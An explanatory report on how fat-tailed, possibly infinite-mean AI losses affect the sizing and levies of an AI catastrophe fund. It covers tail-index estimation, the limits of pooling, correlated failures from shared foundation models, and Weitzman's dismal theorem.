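# Fat-tailed AI losses and how to size a catastrophe fund

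## What a catastrophe fund is and what its designers must know about losses

A catastrophe fund is a pool of money that an industry builds up in advance to pay for the rare, very large harms it causes. One example is the US fund for oil spills, which Congress financed with a tax on each barrel of oil. A fund's designers must decide how much it should hold and how much to charge the firms. They usually start both calculations from the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost of these harms, including years in which none occur.

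Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) may lack that starting point, because some patterns of loss have no finite average. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that uncertainty about a catastrophe's scale can also make the expected harm to welfare infinite, a result now known as the dismal theorem.

### How the money moves

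A law names the firms that must pay and the kinds of event the fund covers. The firms pay a levy, a compulsory charge on some measure of their activity (the levy base), such as revenue or computing power. The balance grows until it reaches the fund target, the amount the fund is meant to hold, and after that the levy only has to keep it there. When an event happens, victims file claims and the fund pays them, up to a cap. A backstop, usually a government's promise to pay, covers losses above what the fund can pay.

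Suppose a fund has a target of $80 billion and a cap of $100 billion per event. An event costing $130 billion happens early, when the balance is only $60 billion. The fund owes $100 billion, so it spends its balance and borrows the other $40 billion against future levies. The remaining $30 billion falls to the backstop or, if there is none, to the victims. If nobody will lend to the fund, the backstop has to cover losses above $60 billion instead of $100 billion.

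According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the US Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into similar layers. Ordinary insurers cover the first layer, the nuclear industry collectively covers a much larger second layer, and the government backs both. Reactor owners pay most of their share only after an accident, so the second layer is a promise to pay rather than money already set aside.

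Collecting in advance matters because the firm that causes a catastrophe may not survive it. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it owes more than it can pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which few if any parties could be held to account after an AI catastrophe.

### Whether AI has one

As of December 2026, there is no known catastrophe fund for AI and no known bill to create one. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed the registration document for its first public sale of shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company told investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026),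 in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) notes that sprawling disclosures are common. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because a company knows what cover it has managed to buy. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover a far smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

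Several proposals come close to a catastrophe fund. Trout proposes that the government indemnify AI developers in return for mandatory fees based on risk, but he recommends spending the fees on safety research, so they would not build up as a reserve for claims. An article in Lawfare proposes that all frontier AI firms jointly cover whatever the firm responsible for a catastrophe cannot pay, but they would owe nothing until the catastrophe happened. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose an insurer that the frontier companies own together. Gregory Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, asks Congress to prepare a layered backstop like the one for the nuclear industry.

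Legislatures have so far treated raising money from AI companies and addressing AI catastrophes as separate matters. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of the biggest AI firms for a sovereign wealth fund, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports. Either bill would raise a great deal of money from the industry, but neither sets any aside for catastrophe claims. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

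### Describing losses that have not happened

Nobody can list the future costs of AI accidents, but a designer can work with a probability distribution, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible size of loss. The example used from here on is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of real AI risk:

- Each year there is a 10% chance of one AI event that costs at least $1 billion, and a 90% chance of none.
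- Given an event, the chance that its cost exceeds *x* billion dollars is *x* to the power −α.

The $1 billion floor is similar to the damage threshold in a bill that Anthropic drafted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion.

The second rule is a power law, and α (alpha) is its tail index. With α = 1.0, the chance that an event costs more than $10 billion is one in 10, and the chance that it costs more than $100 billion is one in 100. Each tenfold increase in cost divides the probability by the same number, whatever the starting cost. That number is 10 when α = 1.0, about 32 when α = 1.5, and about 6 when α = 0.8. A smaller α therefore means more probability in the tail, the part of the distribution with the extreme outcomes.

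A quantile and the mean each summarize a distribution of losses in a single figure. A quantile is the loss that a given share of outcomes fall below. The median is the 50% quantile, and a "1-in-200-year loss" is the 99.5% quantile of the yearly loss. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Some distributions have no finite mean, although every distribution has quantiles.

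| Given that an event happens | α = 1.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $1.6 billion | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Cost that one event in 100 exceeds | $22 billion | $100 billion | $316 billion |
| Chance of a cost above $1 trillion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Mean cost | $3 billion | infinite | infinite |

The medians are nearly the same, so someone who had experienced two or three typical events could not tell which column described their losses. But the columns differ as much as possible in the bottom row.

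Splitting the mean into bands by event cost shows why it can be infinite. When α = 1.0, events costing between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute about $2.3 billion to the mean. Events between $10 billion and $100 billion are a tenth as likely and ten times as costly, so they also contribute $2.3 billion, as does every later band, and the total grows without limit. When α = 1.5, the contributions shrink from $2.1 billion to $0.6 billion to $0.2 billion and so on, and they add up to $3 billion. When α = 0.8, they grow from $2.3 billion to $3.7 billion to $5.9 billion and so on. A power law has a finite mean only if α is greater than 1, and in this example the mean cost of an event is then α/(α − 1) billion dollars. With a 10% chance of an event each year, the expected annual loss is $300 million when α = 1.5 and infinite, so unusable, in the other two cases.

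### What counts as a fat tail

Distributions like these are usually called "fat-tailed", but the term has no agreed definition, as William Nordhaus points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The two definitions used here differ enough to cause confusion.

Weitzman calls a tail fat when the distribution's moment generating function is infinite. This function is the average of e^(*tx*) over all possible losses *x*, weighted by their probabilities, where *t* is some positive number. Since e^(*tx*) grows exponentially with the size of the loss, the average is infinite, however small *t* is, if the probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially. Power laws are therefore fat-tailed. So is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The normal distribution is thin-tailed, and so is any distribution with a largest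 possible value.

The narrower definition, which Nordhaus takes from a 1984 classification by the statistician Eugene Schuster, calls only power-law tails fat. A distribution is thin-tailed if its range is finite and medium-tailed if its tail declines exponentially, so the normal distribution becomes medium-tailed and the lognormal is no longer fat-tailed.

The lognormal distribution is fat-tailed in Weitzman's sense, but its mean is always finite, so "fat tail" and "infinite mean" should be kept apart. A lognormal loss with a median of $2 billion and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale has a mean of about $6.2 billion. Its chance of exceeding $100 billion is about 0.5%, half the figure for the power law with α = 1.0. For losses above $1 trillion, the power law's probability is nearly sixty times the lognormal's. The two distributions look fairly similar over the range where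 a designer might hope to have some data, but they differ greatly beyond it.

Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's definition is also the condition for the dismal theorem, which makes it "tautological" to say that fat tails produce the theorem's result. The objection is fair, but it matters less for a fund. A lognormal tail can empty a fund as thoroughly as a power law can, so the wider definition is more useful as a warning, and this report uses "fat tail" in that sense from here on. Losses with a fat tail in this sense may or may not have an average.

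Loss distributions with the same finite average can have very different tails. A thin-tailed exponential distribution can have the same $3 billion mean as the power law with α = 1.5. Under both, the chance that an event costs more than $10 billion is between 3% and 4%. The chance that it costs more than $100 billion is one in 1,000 under the power law and about three in a quadrillion under the exponential. This is why, as Weitzman says, an analyst who knows the tails are thin can cut the distribution off at some point and still get an accurate answer. With fat tails, there is no general assurance that the answer will be accurate.

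### Money loss, covered loss and welfare loss

"Is the expected loss defined?" has no single answer, because "loss" can mean three things.

Money loss is harm counted in currency, whoever bears it. All the figures in the table are money losses. In the example, money loss has a finite mean when α = 1.5 but not when α is 1.0 or 0.8. The example sets no upper limit on losses, which is unrealistic. When α = 0.8, an event has a one in 10,000 chance of costing more than $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. An analyst can make the mean finite by imposing a loss cap, written *H*, above which no loss can go, but the mean then depends on the choice of *H*. If *H* is $10 trillion and any larger loss is counted as exactly that, the mean cost of an event when α = 0.8 is about $28 billion. Raising *H* to $100 trillion increases the mean to $46 billion.

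Covered loss is the part of the money loss that the fund must pay. The law caps this amount, however large the loss, so its mean is finite for any α. With a cap of $100 billion per event, the expected covered loss per year is $280 million when α = 1.5, $561 million when α = 1.0, and $856 million when α = 0.8. A levy could be based on these figures, but somebody else must bear the losses above the cap. If the government provides an unlimited backstop, its expected payment is $20 million a year when α = 1.5 and infinite when α = 1.0 or 0.8.

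Welfare loss is harm measured in utility, the economist's measure of how well off people are, and it depends on who loses the money. A $1 billion loss spread over 300 million people costs each about $3, which few would notice. The same loss spread over 10,000 households costs each $100,000 and would ruin many of them. Economists describe the difference with a number for risk aversion, η (eta), which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. In the standard formula, an extra dollar becomes worth 1/*f*^η times as much when consumption falls to a fraction *f* of its old level. With η = 2, someone who has lost half their consumption values an extra dollar four times as highly, and someone who has lost nine-tenths values it a hundred times as highly.

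Welfare loss can have an infinite mean even when the money loss is small and bounded. Suppose a person with $100,000 and no other means of support faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it. The expected money loss is 10 cents. In the standard formula with η at 1 or above, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the expected welfare loss is infinite. It is disputed whether the formula is credible so close to zero, and Nordhaus thinks its implications there are unrealistic. He also shows that fat tails alone do not make expected utility unbounded. That depends on both how fat the tail is and how large η is, so a designer cannot tell from α alone whether the expected welfare loss is finite.

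## Testing whether an average loss exists

When money losses follow a power law, the tail index α alone determines whether they have a finite average, which is not true of welfare losses. However, the designer has to estimate α from data, and very large losses are rare in any dataset.

### The mean of a power law

The mean of a loss equals the area under its exceedance curve, which gives the chance of a loss larger than *x* for every *x*. In the running example every event costs at least $1 billion. The curve therefore stays at 1 until *x* reaches 1 (in billions) and then falls as *x*^(−α). The flat stretch has an area of 1. The falling stretch, measured up to some limit *H*, has an area of

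(*H*^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), or ln *H* when α = 1.

If α is above 1, *H*^(1−α) approaches 0 as *H* grows, and the area approaches 1/(α − 1). Adding the area under the flat stretch gives 1 + 1/(α − 1), which equals the α/(α − 1) from the previous section. If α is 1 or below, the area grows without bound as *H* increases.

The formula also shows that a finite mean can be nearly useless. The mean is $6 billion when α = 1.2, $11 billion when α = 1.1 and $21 billion when α = 1.05. An error of 0.05 in α, which is tiny for this field, can double the expected loss.

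### Why past losses always seem to have an average

Any list of past losses has a finite average, because it is a finite list of finite numbers. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in their review, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, that this does not rule out an infinite mean for the underlying distribution. As independent losses accumulate, their average approaches the mean if the mean is finite, by the law of large numbers, but eventually grows past any figure if the mean is infinite.

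In the example with α = 0.8, the average loss would typically be about $15 billion after 100 events, $30 billion after 1,000, and $55 billion after 10,000. Most new events are small and lower the average slightly, but occasionally an enormous one raises it sharply. If 100 events have averaged $15 billion, a single further event of $1.5 trillion doubles the average, and there is about a one in four chance of at least one that large among the next 100. During a period without such an event, the average would seem to an analyst to be converging.

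Even when α = 1.5 and the mean exists, the sample average approaches it slowly. The typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of events, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many events. The example averages one event per decade, so collecting the first hundred would take about 1,000 years.

### Four tests of the tail

Analysts therefore study the shape of the tail instead of the average. They usually start by plotting each recorded loss on logarithmic scales, with its size on the horizontal axis and the share of losses at least that large on the vertical axis. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of −α, so a slope shallower than −1 points to an infinite mean.

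Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, remark that people often abuse this plot. For example, the lognormal distribution from the previous section always has a finite mean, but between $10 billion and $100 billion its line has an average slope of −1.49, almost exactly the slope of the power law with α = 1.5. The line steepens clearly, to −2.4, only between $100 billion and $1 trillion. With few data, the plot ends before the line steepens, and its last three points represent three, two and one events.

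A second plot shows the mean excess. The analyst picks a threshold, averages the amounts by which larger losses exceed it, and repeats this for higher thresholds. The plot is a flat line for an exponential distribution and a rising line for a power law with α above 1. For the power law, the mean excess over a threshold *v* is *v*/(α − 1). When α = 1.5, losses above $10 billion exceed that threshold by $20 billion on average, and losses above $100 billion exceed it by $200 billion.

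Chen and Wang warn that this plot cannot diagnose an infinite-mean tail, which is the case that matters most here. If α is 1 or below, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, but the mean excess calculated from a sample is always finite, so the plot still shows a line. Small samples also make the right-hand end of the plot unreliable for any α, because the average above the second-largest loss is based on a single loss.

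The Hill method estimates α itself. It works when the mean is infinite because it uses logarithms of losses, which have a finite average for any α. The steps are:

1. Take the *k* largest losses.
2. Divide each by the smallest of them and take the natural logarithm.
3. Average the *k* logarithms. One divided by that average is the estimate of α.

The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √*k*. Suppose the five largest losses on record are $2, $3, $5, $12 and $60 billion. The logarithms of these losses, each divided by the smallest, average 1.30, so the estimate is 0.77. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4, though this is crude with so few losses. Without the $60 billion event, the estimate from the other four is 1.28, which is above 1, so the mean seems to exist only if that event is left out.

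The same formula shows roughly how much data is enough. If the estimate is 0.8, the interval excludes 1 only when the tail contains at least 62 losses. Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of records as the tail, so the analyst needs about 1,200 to 6,200 recorded losses.

The final test is to vary *k*, which moves the threshold where the tail begins. If the losses follow a power law, the estimate should hardly change over some range of thresholds. Chen and Wang show this for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the estimate levels off near 0.85. They also cite a series of AT&T share data for which the estimate never levels off. With few losses, a stretch can look level by chance, or no stretch may be long enough to judge.

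The choice of threshold can change whether the mean appears to exist, as in *Time dynamics of cyber risk* by Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023). They applied two automatic rules for choosing the threshold to publicly reported operational losses, meaning losses from failures of processes, people or systems. For losses caused by negligence, one rule kept the 353 largest and gave an α of 1.13, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.25. The other kept 1,179 and gave 0.85, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.90. Both intervals are narrow, but the mean exists only under the first. They conflict because they leave out the uncertainty about where the tail starts. Using more losses narrows the interval but risks including ordinary losses that do not belong to the tail.

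### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb think an infinite mean is usually an illusion. A bank worth $10 billion cannot lose more than $10 billion, so a model that allows it a $15 billion loss describes something that makes no difference to the bank. The limit is so far above most recorded losses that the data look the same as data from an unlimited power law. They propose to put the limit back and calculate a "shadow" mean, so called because it is not visible in the data:

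1. Choose the largest possible loss, *H*, and a lower limit, *L*.
2. Replace every loss *Y* with *Z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)). Far below *H*, *Z* is almost the same as *Y*. As *Y* approaches *H*, *Z* goes to infinity, so *Z* has no upper limit.
3. Fit a power-law tail to the values of *Z* above a high threshold.
4. Convert the fitted tail back into values of *Y* and calculate its mean, which *H* keeps finite.

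Taleb and Cirillo (2015) stress in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, an earlier paper on the method, that the method differs from cutting the distribution off at *H* because the conversion is smooth. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies it to pandemics. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to wars and finds that, for a minimum size of 145,000, the shadow standard deviation of casualties is about three times the one calculated directly from the record. If the choice of *H* is sound, the historical record badly understates how much war casualties can vary.

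One objection to the shadow mean is that it depends on *H*, just as the mean under a simple cap does. In the running example with α = 0.8, it is about $25 billion if *H* is $10 trillion and about $42 billion if *H* is $100 trillion. The data cannot show which *H* is right because, as Cirillo and Taleb argue, limited and unlimited tails look alike up to the largest loss observed. Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite but warn that bounding an infinite-mean model can give "varying or even misleading results".

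How serious this is depends on the hazard. Earthquakes have a physical limit. *Earthquake Size Distribution and Earthquake Insurance* (Kagan, 1997) reports that seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's physical size, follows a power law with an exponent of 2/3, which would imply infinite total energy without a cutoff or a taper. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population. The bank example applies poorly to a catastrophe fund, because Cirillo and Taleb count only the bank's own losses and explicitly exclude any that spread to others, while a catastrophe fund exists to pay for harm to others. An AI company's market value does not limit the damage its systems can do.

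The shadow mean is therefore useful once someone has justified a value of *H*, but it is not a test of whether an average exists, because choosing *H* already assumes one does.

### Tail indices of other hazards

AI has no long record of catastrophes, so a designer may look at other hazards for a plausible range of α. Nordhaus estimated the tails of economic disasters, but those matter more for the objections to Weitzman. In the table below, the cyber rows are Hill estimates by Eling and colleagues from Advisen and SAS, two commercial databases of reported losses. The other rows come from Chen and Wang's review, which gives few error ranges.

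| Hazard and data | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | none given |
| Wind catastrophe losses | about 0.7 | none given |
| Wildfire suppression costs, Alberta | about 0.85 | none given |
| Earthquake losses, from seismic theory | 0.6 to 1.5 | none given |
| Deaths in pandemics and major earthquakes | below 1 | none given |
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | two lines significantly below 1 |
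| Malicious cyber losses, Advisen (87 in the tail) | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.02 |
| Malicious cyber losses, SAS (67 in the tail) | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.07 |
| Negligent cyber losses, Advisen (34 in the tail) | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.74 |
| Negligent cyber losses, SAS (43 in the tail) | 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.46 |

Chen and Wang also report that infinite-mean power laws fit the sizes of wars well, though they give no figure for α.

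Most of these estimates are below 1, but the table probably exaggerates how common such values are. Chen and Wang wrote their review to show that infinite-mean models matter, and they say their list is only an illustration. They also mention a standard document from the Swiss insurance regulator, which sets default values of α between 1 and 2 for most major damage insurance. Only one of the four cyber intervals lies wholly below 1.

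By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses cyber complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie and finds a finite expected loss. The two results could both be correct, because police complaints and commercial databases of reported losses may cover different victims, and α may differ between them.

Researchers have argued longest over the bank losses. The figures come from Moscadelli's 2004 study of data collected by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Chen and Wang count six of the eight business lines with an estimate below 1, while Cirillo and Taleb, citing the same study, name only three whose tails are too fat for a finite mean.

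Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examined what such tails would mean for a bank's capital. Cirillo and Taleb explain that the paper identified a "one loss causes ruin problem", in which a single loss from a distribution with an infinite mean can use up all the capital the bank must hold and even exceed the bank's whole value. They add that if one business line has an infinite mean loss, so does the entire bank. The same applies to a catastrophe fund that covers several kinds of AI harm. If α is 1.5 for software failures and 0.8 for engineered pandemics, the combined money loss has no finite mean, however rare the pandemics are.

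### When pooling does not help

Insurance normally works because independent losses average out. Suppose *n* firms each suffer an independent loss and split the total equally. Each firm's share exceeds a large amount *x* mainly when one of the losses exceeds *nx*. That can happen in *n* ways, each with probability (*nx*)^(−α). The chance of a share above *x* is therefore about *n*^(1−α) times the chance a firm would face on its own.

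With ten firms and α = 1.5, that factor is 0.32, so pooling removes about two-thirds of the risk. With α = 0.8 it is 1.58, so every member is more likely to face a very large bill than if it had stayed out. With α = 1.0 the factor is 1, but the approximation leaves out a small increase in risk. When two firms pool, the chance that each firm's share exceeds $10 billion is 11.5%, compared with 10% for a firm alone.

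Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for independent power-law losses with the same α of 1 or below, pooling raises the chance that a member's loss exceeds any given amount above the minimum, not just an extreme one. Members pay more often but less each time, and the higher frequency outweighs the smaller payments at every loss level. The result also holds when losses occur only after rare triggering events, as in the running example. It never holds for losses with a finite mean, except trivially when all the losses are identical. Expected utility can't rank the two arrangements, because for a risk-averse firm both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

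Other work has relaxed the assumptions. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading losses more widely steadily increases the risk, and extends the analysis to bounded losses and to some losses that tend to occur together. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) summarizes further extensions to risks that are not identical.

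Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, describe a related failure that is easier to repair. In their model the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully, but insurers with limited liability and heavy-tailed losses may still choose not to offer catastrophe cover or take part in reinsurance. They suggest that a central agency could coordinate the insurers. A compulsory levy could do this by making every firm join at once. It could not help if α is below 1 and losses have no practical limit, because pooling would then increase each firm's risk.

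A fund may still be worth having in that case, since its main purpose is to have money ready for victims. But its designer cannot assume that a fund with more members needs less money per member.

All of this assumes that losses are independent, and AI losses often will not be. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A defect in one provider's model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats independence as one of six conditions for insurability and calls this concentration the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one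 client but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that hits many clients at once.

If a shared defect causes the same loss at all ten firms, each firm's share of the total equals the loss it would have had alone, so the two-thirds reduction for α = 1.5 disappears. When α is below 1, pooling gives no reduction even without a shared defect. Chen and Wang cite a result in which stronger dependence makes the tail of an infinite-mean pool smaller, but this only brings the pool closer to being as good as no pool.

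Dependence between claims also affects how α is estimated. A thousand claims from one faulty model count as a single catastrophe, and entering them as a thousand losses would hide the size of the event and make the Hill method's standard error far too small.

### What AI incident records can show about α

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports "signs of thickening tails" in the losses from AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Its evidence is a series of cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false claims in Google's AI search feature. A growing number of wrongful death suits followed, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions. The report also cites Anthropic's Mythos-class models,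 which can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system.

These cases are good evidence that AI can now do more expensive damage than it could in 2022, but weak evidence about α, which the report does not estimate.

One reason is that the largest loss on record grows even when the distribution stays the same. The largest of *n* losses is roughly proportional to *n*^(1/α). If the number of incidents doubles every year, each year's largest loss should be about 60% bigger than the last when α = 1.5, and about 140% bigger when α = 0.8. This growth alone can't explain the jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars, but the cases were not chosen by finding each year's largest loss.

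A change of scale could explain much more. If companies let agents handle transactions ten times as large, every loss might become ten times as large. The line on the logarithmic plot would move to the right but keep its slope, so α would not change. The fund would still be in much greater danger, because with the same number of incidents, losses above $1 billion would become about 32 times as frequent if α = 1.5 and about 6 times as frequent if α = 0.8. Strictly, "thickening" means that α is falling, and a few striking cases are not enough to distinguish this from growth in scale.

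The report does measure how often incidents occur. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years. The report warns that the data are too noisy, and cover too short a period, for strong conclusions. But α describes how severe incidents are, so the worst incidents could become more extreme even if incidents per task kept falling.

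Research on cyber losses shows roughly how much more data it would take. The Advisen database contains more than 111,000 incidents, but Eling and colleagues found a known financial loss for only 5,789 of them, and they estimated the tail for malicious attacks from 87 losses. Even with two decades of records, they could not settle whether the tail was thickening. In their introduction, they report a falling α for malicious attacks and a stable or rising one for negligence, but in their results section they describe nearly the opposite for financial losses.

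AI records are also short of large losses. Apart from copyright suits over training data, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives no loss figure close to $1 billion, the smallest event size in the running example. Estimating α from losses of $10 million would help only if the same power law held for losses a hundred to ten thousand times larger. That is doubtful because most small losses come from one company's use of an AI system, while the largest would probably come from a failure in a shared model or from deliberate misuse.

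The report still recommends a shared database of incidents, which could show how often AI systems fail and what ordinary failures cost. If it recorded which model was involved, it could also show how often one defect harms many firms. To estimate α, a designer has little evidence except the estimates for other hazards, which mostly lie between about 0.6 and 1.5. The mean exists only if α is above 1, so these estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. For such cases, Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of losses, such as quantiles, instead of averages.

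## When expected welfare loss has no limit: Weitzman's dismal theorem

The tail index α describes money losses, and AI has not yet caused enough large losses to estimate it. Weitzman's dismal theorem also assumes limited data, but it concerns welfare. It shows that uncertainty about the spread of outcomes can make expected marginal utility infinite, even if the outcomes would have a thin tail once their spread was known.

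### The model

Weitzman uses two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away, and lets one person stand for the whole of society. This person consumes one unit now and an uncertain amount *C* later, after all damage from the catastrophe. Utility follows the standard formula with constant risk aversion η:

*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1−η) / (1 − η)

An extra unit of consumption is then worth *C*^(−η).

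The argument uses log consumption, *Y* = ln *C*. Each tenfold fall in consumption lowers *Y* by 2.3. Consumption can keep falling tenfold without reaching zero, so *Y* has no lower limit.

The theorem is about how much consumption the person would give up now for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. This amount equals expected marginal utility, the average of e^(−η*Y*), multiplied by an impatience factor that the examples below leave out.

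Suppose first that *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation *s*, which Weitzman calls the scale. The price is e^(−ημ + η²*s*²/2), which is finite for every *s* but rises steeply as *s* grows. With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 1.02 when *s* = 0.1, 7.4 when *s* = 1, and about 66 million when *s* = 3. Someone who does not know *s* has to average the price over its possible values, so even a small probability of a large *s* can raise the average a lot.

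### Why the price becomes infinite

The proof is easiest to follow in the normal case, which Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, works through in full:

1. Before seeing any data, the person gives each possible scale a weight proportional to *s*^(−*k*). A larger *k* means more confidence that the scale is small. Only weights of this form stay the same when the units of measurement change.
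2. The person then sees *n* observations of *Y*, which Weitzman loosely compares to the findings of *n* scientific studies. A very wide bell curve is low everywhere, so each observation multiplies the weight on a large scale by about 1/*s*. After *n* observations, that weight is proportional to *s*^(−(*n*+*k*)).
3. The person averages the normal curves for all values of *s*, using these weights. The result is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with stretched tails. Its density is proportional to [1 + (*y* − μ)²/(*nv*)]^(−(*n*+*k*)/2), where *v* is the variance of the observations. Far from the mean, it falls as a power law with exponent *n* + *k*.
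4. To get the price, the person multiplies this density by marginal utility, e^(−η*y*), and adds up over all values of *y*. As *y* falls, the density shrinks like a power while marginal utility grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually beats any power, so the sum is infinite.

More data raise *n* and make the tail thinner, but a power law with an exponent of 1,000 still loses to an exponential in the end. (The 2009 article gives the Student-t distribution *n* + *k* degrees of freedom. Its own formula implies *n* + *k* − 1.)

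An invented example shows how far into the tail the problem starts. Suppose the person expects consumption to stay at today's level, and ten observations of *Y* have a standard deviation of 0.46. A fall of one standard deviation then leaves about 63% of today's consumption. Let *k* = 1 and η = 2.

| Consumption falls below | Chance if *s* is known to be 0.46 | Chance if *s* is estimated from ten observations | Value of an extra unit at that level | Third column times fourth |
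|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 | 100 | 0.027 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 1.3 million | 10,000 | 0.008 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10^50 | 1 in 57 million | 1 million | 0.017 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 10^88 | 1 in 930 million | 100 million | 0.11 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 10^197 | 1 in 50 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

The last column falls at first, then rises without limit. An analyst who stopped at a 99% loss of consumption would see only the fall and might conclude that the rest of the tail could be ignored. If *s* were known, the corresponding figures would shrink towards zero.

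Weitzman shows that an unknown scale produces a power-law tail for almost any starting distribution, not only the normal. This includes distributions with a largest and smallest possible value, because nobody knows how far apart those values are. The result also holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. One way to avoid the result is to give large scales far less weight at the start, for example by ruling out every *s* above some limit, but the price then depends on that limit.

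The theorem is strictly about marginal utility, and "infinite expected welfare loss" is a slightly stronger claim. In the normal case, expected utility also falls to minus infinity if η is above 1. If η is exactly 1, utility is *Y*, which has a finite average whenever *n* + *k* is above 2, but the price is still infinite.

The theorem's proof combines two earlier results. Michael Schwarz proved the one about power-law tails in a 1999 dissertation. John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) showed how easily expected utility ceases to exist under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Weitzman with combining the two results and working out what they meant for climate economics. Millner finds no fault with the mathematics but considers the assumptions controversial, and Nordhaus argues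 that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman makes the expected welfare loss finite by assuming that consumption has a floor, *D* (for "death"), comparable to the level at which a person starves. Utility at the floor is zero, and marginal utility stops rising there.

To set the floor, he uses a number λ (lambda), modelled on the value of a statistical life. It measures how much extra consumption a person would need to accept a small risk of death. If λ = 100, someone would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death in exchange for 1% more consumption.

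This determines *D*. Accepting a small risk *q* costs the person *q* times the utility of staying alive at current consumption. The compensation is λ*q* units of consumption, each worth one unit of utility at the current level. The two are equal when λ equals the utility of current life, measured from death. Substituting the utility formula and solving for *D* gives

*D* = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

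With η = 2, this is 1/(1 + λ). The floor is about 0.01 of current consumption when λ = 100 and about 0.001 when λ = 1,000. Weitzman takes 100 as a rough figure for an individual life and hopes, at best, that it is accurate to within a factor of ten. But in his application λ stands for the value of civilization, or of life on Earth, which he presumes is much higher and for which no market or survey gives a figure.

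In his best-known example, λ = 1,000, η = 2 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Society would give up as much as 83% of its consumption to remove this risk. Expected utility is 99.5% of λ, or 995, if society lives with the risk, and 1,001 − 1/(1 − *w*) if it gives up a share *w* of consumption to remove it. The two are equal when 1/(1 − *w*) = 6, so *w* is five-sixths, or about 83%.

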